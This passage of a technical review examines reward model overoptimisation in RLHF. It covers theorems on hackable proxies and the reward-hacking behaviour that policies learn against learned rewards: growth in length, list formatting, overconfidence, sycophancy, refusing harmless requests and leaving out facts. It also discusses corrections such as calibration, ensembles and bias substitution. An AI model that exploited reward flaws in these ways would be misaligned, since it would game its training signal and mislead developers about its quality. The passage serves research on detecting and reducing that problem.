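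Disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives a disappointment of 0.54; the original figure was 0.22. In that case, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If the estimates are all equally noisy, picking the highest is still a good rule. The only harm is that the analyst expects too much, whereas overoptimisation also lowers the true reward.

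Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates towards a prior, which is the distribution of true values that the analyst considers plausible before seeing any estimates. Suppose true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates add noise with the same standard deviation. The correct adjustment is to halve every estimate. The highest of three estimates averages 1.20 before halving and 0.60 after, which matches the average true value of the chosen option. The disappointment disappears because each adjusted estimate equals the average true value of options with that estimate.

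Shrinking a reward model's scores in the same way, according to its typical error on held-out data, would still leave the overrated kind of answer with the highest score. Halving all the scores, for example, does not change their order, so best-of-n sampling picks exactly the same answers. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving them has the same effect as doubling β.

To fix this, the developer would have to shrink the overrated score much more than the others. That requires knowing that no data support the score, and how wrong the network tends to be where data are missing. A prior that correctly described the network's errors everywhere would solve both problems, but held-out data can't supply it because they contain almost no examples like the overrated one. Ben-Haim raises a similar objection to the Bayesian remedy in general, asking where the analyst would get the probability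 distributions. Collecting more comparisons from the same source reduces noise, but ten times as many would still include, on average, only 0.1 examples of the overrated kind.

### When does low test error guarantee a good policy?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) generalises the one-in-a-million example. It calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. The paper assumes training finds a policy that is optimal for the reward model.

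If every possible answer has some probability in the data, a small enough ε does make the distribution safe, because the error on each answer must go to zero as the average error does. But this ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. For a single prompt whose rarest answer has probability one in a million, with L = 0.1, ε must be below about 0.00000007. The paper proves that this requirement is tight up to a factor of √2. Language models give most long answers probabilities far below one in a million, so no realistic test could confirm that the error is small enough.

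For a fixed ε, the paper shows that many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and all the answers that policy gives have a combined probability below ε in the data. The proof uses a reward model that gives those answers the highest scores and is correct everywhere else. Its average error is below ε, yet the bad policy is optimal for it.

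No data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no answers in common. The probabilities of all answers under the distribution add up to 1, so for at least one of these policies, the total probability of its answers must be ε or less. The paper's example is a chatbot that could give harmful answers in many different styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. If ε is 1%, a hundred such styles are enough.

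Another theorem covers RLHF with Bradley-Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. Data from the initial policy are unsafe if, for every prompt, that policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. The threshold depends on the strength of the penalty, as the 13.8β in the earlier example suggests. A test on typical answers can miss an error of that size on a rare one.

These negative results all assume that training could produce any reward model that fits the data well, including the worst one. But according to the paper's summary, deep learning usually does better than the worst case. The paper leaves open how much of the failure seen in practice comes from the mechanism it describes. The theorems do show that low test error alone does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimise. A convincing argument for safety would also need evidence about how the model scores answers it has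 never seen.

### Ranking every answer correctly is not enough

Even perfect accuracy on held-out data does not rule out the failure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model gives them proxy rewards of 3, 1 and 0. The model ranks the answers correctly, so it gets every comparison right. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

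Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when policies can vary freely. Their result requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which means that there is some policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial (one of the two rewards is the same for every policy). For a single prompt, this follows because a policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its answers, so it is linear in the policy's probabilities. Unless two linear functions increase in the same direction or one is constant, some small step increases one and decreases the other. The result holds even for only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

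If the policies are restricted to a finite set, a proxy can omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable, and it either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since more proxy reward never means less true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

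This definition is so strict that a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the reversal is tiny and training is very unlikely to move from one policy to the other. In the three-answer example, a policy fully optimised for the proxy still gives the best answer every time. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to actual hacking, and that only experiments can show how often it does.

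*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory to agents that have the right reward but plan with an imperfect model of how the world responds to their actions. The paper calls such a model exploitable if one policy earns more total reward than another under the model but less in reality. Skalse and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because a policy's total reward is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of what happens next.

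The new proof compares gradients, which point in the direction of steepest improvement. If the gradients under the model and in reality point in different directions at some policy, a small change to that policy improves one total and worsens the other. If they point the same way wherever neither is zero, the model and reality rank all policies alike. So on any policy set containing an open set, a model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, again except in trivial cases. The same argument proves the theorem about rewards as a special case.

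Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite set of policies always allows some useful unhackable proxy reward. The 2026 paper adds a technical condition missing from that theorem, then gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions do not guarantee an unexploitable world model.

The paper also gives a limit on how large the reversals can be. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, the planner looks about H steps ahead, and the model's predicted probabilities are wrong by at most δ (in total variation distance) for every action in every situation. Then a policy that beats another by more than about δH² under the model cannot lose to it by more than that in reality. With δ = 0.001, this limit is about 0.1 out of a possible 10 when H is 10, but about 10 out of a possible 100 when H is 100. The limit depends on the largest error anywhere, including in situations the data never cover,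 and the average error on held-out data does not measure it.

### How typical are the worst cases?

None of these theorems gives a probability of failure, and in experiments the outcome depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues had the small language model Phi-3-Mini answer school mathematics problems, and used each of four reward models to select the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without selection. The other three raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%, although the density ratio was capped at 8,192 in every case.

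With the smallest reward model, their alternative penalty produced a gain of 0.9% instead of a loss, though that gain is within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, it did about as well as best-of-n. They reported the penalty's results at the best β but kept n fixed for best-of-n, which favours the penalty. On the other hand, the answers were either right or wrong, and the theory predicts little advantage over a well-tuned best-of-n on such tasks.

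Benchmark accuracy partly predicts how well a reward model will work in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports training policies with proximal policy optimisation against reward models with different benchmark scores. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good ones.

A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more within that range. Results dropped significantly when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. The drop was largest when the reward model and the policy had started from different base models, and even top-scoring reward models then often failed to improve the policy. A benchmark tests every reward model on the same fixed answers, so a reward model's score cannot reflect which policy a developer will later train against it.

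## How do spurious features such as length grow under optimisation?

A feature grows under optimisation when the reward model gives higher scores for it and the policy can easily produce more of it. Length is the best-studied example. People often prefer the longer of two answers because it has more content, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher. If the training data contain no very long answers, they don't show the length at which scores should stop rising.

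### A line that fits perfectly

Suppose the true value of an answer rises by 0.3 for every 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by 0.2 for every further 100 words because the extra words are padding. All the answers in the training data have between 100 and 300 words. A straight line fits them perfectly and also ranks every held-out pair from the same source correctly.

| Words | True value | Value predicted by the line |
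|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 800 | −0.1 | 2.4 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the line already fits such data without error. A neural network can also fit curves, but nothing in these data would make its fit bend at 300 words.

The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows how this error changes a policy. Suppose β is 0.2 and the initial policy writes one 800-word answer for every thousand 300-word answers. The line scores the longer answer 1.5 points higher, so optimisation multiplies its relative frequency by e^(1.5/0.2), or about 1,800. The policy now writes nearly two 800-word answers for every 300-word one. Optimising for the true values would instead have made 800-word answers about 150 times rarer relative to 300-word ones.

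In this example, length is part of quality up to a point. Other features, such as a confident tone, may correlate with quality in the data without contributing to it. In both cases the policy can easily raise its score by producing more of the feature. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that optimisation favours surface features because producing more of them is easier than reasoning better.

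### How much of the gain was length

The best-known measurements of growth in length come from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three data sets: human comparisons of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by readers' votes (Stack) and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). During training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

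To separate length from other improvements, one study sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Improvements within buckets accounted for 53.4% of the gain in proxy reward on Stack, 27.2% on RLCD and 2.0% on WebGPT. The rest came from moving to longer answers. The WebGPT figure is rough because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as the original ones. It was 15.1% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept answer lengths closer to those before training. On Stack, the initial answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain from writing more.

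Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models, the policy trained this way on the WebGPT data set beat the initial policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On the other two data sets, the length-only policies did slightly better than those trained on the learned reward.

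Bias towards length among the judges may explain part of the result, but not all of it. The longest of eight answers from the initial WebGPT policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length won more often with only 118 tokens. The researchers guess that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and other easy ways of filling space, so the policy learned to write more descriptively. Some of the added length was therefore probably useful.

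The reward models gave length more weight than the data seem to justify. The longer answer was the preferred one in only 55.7% to 63.1% of comparisons, depending on the data set. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual comparisons through training and found that the models' predictions stayed uncertain for most of them. The confident predictions, including most of the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns the models could easily learn from noisy judgements.

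### Training runs in 2026

Developers have since curated their preference data to reduce length bias, but answers still grow. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried GRPO with their own length correction. The table gives benchmark scores, with average token counts in brackets.

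| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Standard GRPO | GRPO with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Standard training doubled the length of the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard and raised its score by 13.4 points. The corrected run raised the score slightly more with almost no extra length, so the gain did not require the doubling. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's answers became 2.7 times as long and its score fell.

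The reward model may not cause all of this growth. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving AI-written code, cites evidence that GRPO itself has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Li and colleagues used GRPO in both runs, and their comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

### Which biases persist in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models directly: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. They generally varied one property of an answer while keeping its correctness fixed, and checked whether the score changed.

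To test the effect of length, they had a language model solve school mathematics problems 100 times each, and picked one correct and one wrong solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then asked the same model to rewrite the correct solutions more verbosely, which raised their average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

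| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa has the traditional bias towards longer answers. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when it was much longer. The four newer models are biased towards shorter answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to data curated to remove a preference for long ones.

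Li and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B as their reward model, and their policies' answers became much longer. This model's length bias depends on the kind of text. When Fein and colleagues used it to score 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts, scores rose slightly with length (an average correlation of 0.13 within prompts). On mathematics it favoured shorter answers, so a developer who tested it only there would have expected policies' answers to get shorter.

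Hedging lowered scores in all five models. When "I'm not entirely sure" was added to a correct answer, the share of cases in which it outscored a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The models also usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time.

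To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. An ideal reward model would never favour agreement with the user in these cases, but Skywork-Qwen-8B did so in 24% of them, Skywork-Llama-8B in 31%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B in 43%, AllenAI's model in 58% and DeBERTa in 63%.

Accuracy also varied with the position of the correct option. On multiple-choice mathematics, the standard deviation was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and between 7.6 and 17.2 for the newer models. On general knowledge questions, the effect was much smaller for the newer models.

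The evidence on style is weaker. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how probable the text was under one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. But such text may be better, so the correlations can't show whether the reward models responded to its style or its quality.

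Fein and colleagues tested reward models without training policies against them, so their results show which errors a policy could exploit but not how much it would exploit them. Most of their tasks also had checkable answers, unlike much of what people ask chatbots.

### Attempts at correction

The simplest correction is to balance the data. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the initial one, and judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Some of that drop occurs because longer answers also tend to win in the test data, and the model no longer uses length to predict the winner. On RLCD, accuracy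 fell from 80% to 73.1% and the correlation with length barely changed.

Developers can also add data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate extra pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity.

A length penalty in policy training does not change the reward model. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for length, training failed to raise the reward on two of their three data sets. Li and colleagues explain why subtraction is risky. If an answer of average length scores 0.6, a nearly empty one a tenth as long scores 0.2, and the penalty is 0.5 times length relative to the average, the totals are 0.10 and 0.15, so the nearly empty answer scores higher.

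Li and colleagues instead divide the reward by 1 + α times the relative length, with α = 0.33. The same two answers then get 0.45 and 0.19. A poor answer gains little from being short, because the correction is proportional to the reward. They choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length almost always keeps an above-average reward. The table of their results uses this correction.

Other methods separate length from quality, either inside the reward model or by correcting its scores afterwards. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model separate components for the two. Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues published the same year, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the calibration raised average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

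The curve is fitted to answers to many different prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling chooses among answers to one prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the effect of this mismatch on five reward models. Across all prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer models penalised length after calibration, and in three of them the penalty was stronger than their original length bias. In a separate test on mathematics, calibration made AllenAI's model favour longer answers, and the accuracy of its selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

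These methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a method meant to avoid this. It splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one, the "causal" part. A second predictor predicts human preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail.

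To test CausalRM, its developers added a spurious phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. Policies trained with CausalRM also answered more mathematics questions correctly. It is less clear why the method works, because its causal part is trained to predict preferences, and the planted phrase did predict them in training. Lamparth and colleagues argue that preference data alone can't identify which features are causal without further assumptions.

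Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal features directly. They average the network's final-layer activations over verbose answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1 to get a direction p. For any new answer with activations h, they compute the score from

h − (p · h)p,

which has no component along p. This needs no retraining and only a few hundred examples. With the length direction removed, AllenAI's model scored verbose correct solutions above wrong ones 75.5% of the time instead of 56.2%, with no loss on concise solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique almost eliminated the penalty for hedging.

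The method failed to correct sycophancy. On multiple-choice mathematics, removing the direction for agreement made AllenAI's model agree with wrong suggestions in 88.7% of cases, up from 75.6%. On questions it had got wrong, the model accepted correct suggestions only 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. The network seems to encode useful and harmful agreement in much the same way, so one direction can't separate them.

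Removing the length direction also brought only modest benefits for selected answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 mathematics solutions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for any of the four newer models.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction that works as intended may push the policy towards a different bias. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It happens because features of answers are correlated, so changing the reward for one feature affects others.

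A small calculation shows how. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of length and confidence, and that both features are normally distributed among the initial policy's answers. Under the KL-penalised objective, the average of each feature then moves by

(1/β) × the sum, over both features, of weight × covariance with that feature.

Suppose β, both weights and both variances are 1, and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. Optimisation then raises average length and confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. If the reward for length is removed, optimisation lowers average length by 0.5 and raises confidence by 1, twice as much as before, because the reward for length had been limiting the rise in confidence. If the correlation were +0.5, the same correction would reduce the rise in confidence from 1.5 to 1.

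Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork-Llama-8B reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each value of λ four times.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
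| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strong length penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Its stated confidence also became a less reliable guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy did not change significantly. The proposed explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already give lower scores.

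The loss of accuracy is clearer than its cause. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and the researchers did not check whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence. They also capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for the growth that a length penalty is meant to prevent. Answers grew by only 12 tokens without a penalty, and the strong penalty made them much shorter than they were originally. The policy may therefore have lost accuracy partly because its answers became too short. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

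Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study that re-tested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on three other policies. With the penalty, quality still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse harmless requests. The study did not measure whether the policies refused less often without the penalty.

The theoretical result, which doesn't depend on these experiments, is that no measurement on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction has worked, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the initial policy. Depending on that policy, the correction can succeed, raise quality but also strengthen a second bias, strengthen that bias without any gain, or lower quality. As the calculation with length and confidence shows, this is possible because the outcome depends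 on correlations among the initial policy's answers, which the test set need not share.

They therefore recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward, at least by best-of-n sampling, and measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in its answers. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve found better answers after optimisation but did not check enough other biases. Even the full procedure can rule out substitution only among the features measured. For example, reward models can also overrate list formatting, which the recommended measurements would miss.

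### When length is part of quality

Correcting for length also does harm when it removes credit that longer answers deserve. This happened in Fein and colleagues' test, where the newer reward models often scored a wrong solution above a correct one that explained more.

The clearest measurements come from mathematical reasoning, where a model needs some length to work through a problem. Li and colleagues compared standard GRPO with a version that penalised correct solutions longer than 4,000 tokens. A program checked the answers, so no learned reward model was involved. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, the limit cut the average length from 5,788 to 1,438 tokens and accuracy hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.2%. On problems from a difficult competition, it cut the length from 12,885 to 3,419 tokens, but accuracy was 32.5% compared with 41.0%, because a fixed limit can remove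 necessary work as well as padding.

Sometimes a weaker correction solves the problem. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying partial corrections and measuring quality after optimisation at each strength. If none improves on the uncorrected reward, the correction is removing real information about quality.

No strength of length correction is right in the 800-word example. The fitted line gives 0.3 points per 100 words, and the correction reduces that slope. If it subtracts half the slope, an 800-word answer still scores higher than a 300-word one. If it subtracts the whole slope, all lengths score the same, although a 300-word answer is worth three times as much as a 100-word one. If it subtracts more, the shortest answer scores highest. The true best length is 300 words, and the reward model can learn this only from comparisons that include longer answers.

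## What does disagreement among reward models reveal, and what does it miss?

A developer who has no comparisons of very long answers can't correct the scores a reward model gives them, but would still benefit from a warning that those scores rest on no data. The most popular candidate for such a warning is disagreement among several reward models. Models trained on the same data should give an answer similar scores if the data settle how good it is. Otherwise, the scores depend on chance differences in training and should differ. This works for some errors, but models trained on the same comparisons also share some errors, which disagreement can't reveal.

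### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models with nearly the same held-out accuracy can differ. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

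The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the standard deviation for every task and size was between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Best-of-n sampling revealed differences between them. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same Reddit summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Different pretraining runs | Same pretraining run | By chance |
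|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 50% |
| 4 | 62% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 6% |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 2% |

The dialogue task gave similar results. With 16 answers to choose from, models from different pretraining runs agreed between 41% and 44% of the time, whatever their size.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because several of 64 summaries may be about equally good, but the scores show that some of it is not. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average gain over a random summary was 2.21 points by its own scores, 1.96 by the scores of other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 by the scores of models from different runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when a model with different pretraining scored the choices, and less than half of that shortfall appeared when the scoring model came from the same run. Any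 noisy score would produce some shortfall through the optimiser's curse, but noise alone would not make the shortfall depend on pretraining.

Reinforcement learning increased disagreement among the reward models. Every 2,000 training steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per post from the policy and measured how closely pairs of the models agreed on their ranking. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the two models came from different pretraining runs.

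### Combining the scores

An ensemble needs a rule for turning several scores into one. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. An invented case with five reward models shows how the rules differ:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.86 |
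| B | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 6.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

One model badly overrates answer B. The mean still picks B, while the other three rules pick A.

Those three rules only make sense if the models' scores are comparable, but Bradley-Terry training allows each model's scores for a prompt to be shifted by any constant. If one model's scores are shifted far upwards, they will never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

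They compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. Members of a pretraining ensemble came from different pretraining runs, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged the results. When the largest models chose among 64 Reddit summaries and the ensembles averaged their members' scores, the summaries picked by pretraining ensembles beat the initial policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% for single models. The rule for combining scores mattered less. For pretraining ensembles, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean, and the cautious rules did slightly better only for the smallest models.

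The second judge, the language model PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models. In best-of-n sampling on dialogue, however, its judgements showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further, and the ensembles sometimes failed at that distance. The table shows the larger reward model's average score for dialogue policies trained with the mean rule against the smallest reward models. A smaller β means a weaker KL penalty.

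| β | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the penalty was weakened enough that quality was already falling with the single reward model, quality was still rising with the pretraining ensemble. Halving the penalty again lowered quality with the ensemble too. By this judge's scores, quality did not decline with pretraining ensembles of the two larger sizes of reward model. Overoptimisation appeared greater when PaLM 2 was the judge than when the larger reward model was, which suggests that a judge trained on the same comparisons fails to detect some of it. Pretraining ensembles also take a lot of compute, since a developer has to train several language models from scratch.

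### Errors that every member shares

Better average scores can hide a failure that all members of an ensemble share, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the policies wrote. They trained policies against pretraining ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models and against each member alone.

In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers were lists, and lists were about as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened with three of the five members on their own. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages twice as long from the post, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On news articles, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left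 out numbers, and this happened with every member. (A summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to contradict the article.)

No combining rule can fix this. The mean of five scores that are all too high is too high, and so is their minimum.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to ensembles estimating uncertainty well near the decision boundary but less reliably far from the training data. Near the boundary, two answers get similar scores, so small differences between networks change which answer scores higher, and the networks disagree. Far from the training data, all the networks may extend the same pattern in the same direction.

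The error of reward models can grow much faster than their disagreement. In the straight-line example of answer length, no training answer is longer than 300 words. Suppose five reward models fit slightly different slopes: 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 points per 100 words. Their scores for a 300-word answer range from 0.84 to 0.96, close to the true value of 0.9. Their scores for an 800-word answer range from 2.24 to 2.56, but the true value is −0.1. Between the two lengths, the standard deviation grows from 0.04 to 0.11, while the error of the mean grows from zero to 2.5. Subtracting ten standard deviations from each answer's mean score would still leave the 800-word answer above the 300-word one.

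Disagreement is more useful when the models' errors have no common cause. If one network happens to give high scores to an odd symbol that is absent from the training data, nothing makes the others do the same, and the lowest score among them will probably expose the error.

### Why other experiments reached different conclusions

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement predicted error poorly. They built every ensemble member from the same pretrained model, usually one with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new random final layer and training it on a random half of the comparisons. When they selected 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons of summaries to train the ensemble on, choosing the pairs on which members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

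Gleave and Irving also tested the disagreement itself, because the method of choosing examples might have been at fault. They treated a reward model trained on all the data as the truth, trained ensembles on labels drawn from its predictions, and checked whether members disagreed more where the ensemble was more wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all of them came from one pretrained model. The later comparison of pretraining runs by Eisenstein and colleagues supports this.

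The most encouraging results come from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. The members differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data, so these ensembles should have been among the least diverse.

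Even so, they helped a great deal. Coste and colleagues compared the mean with two cautious rules, the minimum and

mean − λ · variance,

with λ = 0.5 in the main experiments. In best-of-n sampling with flipped labels, the mean rule led to overoptimisation, but neither cautious rule did, even at n = 12,500. Final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single models. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation and needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

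These results are compatible with Gleave and Irving's because the two experiments measured different things. A weak correlation across ordinary comparisons doesn't rule out strong disagreement on the few outputs that one model scores far too high, which are the ones best-of-n sampling selects. Averaging can also improve a score without anyone knowing where the errors are.

The contrast with Eisenstein and colleagues has more to do with what counted as an error. If a gold model overrates lists just as the proxies do, its score won't fall when the policy writes more of them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and checked the outputs for specific habits. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues trained policies for a fixed number of steps, which may be too few for a policy to find the best way to exploit the reward.

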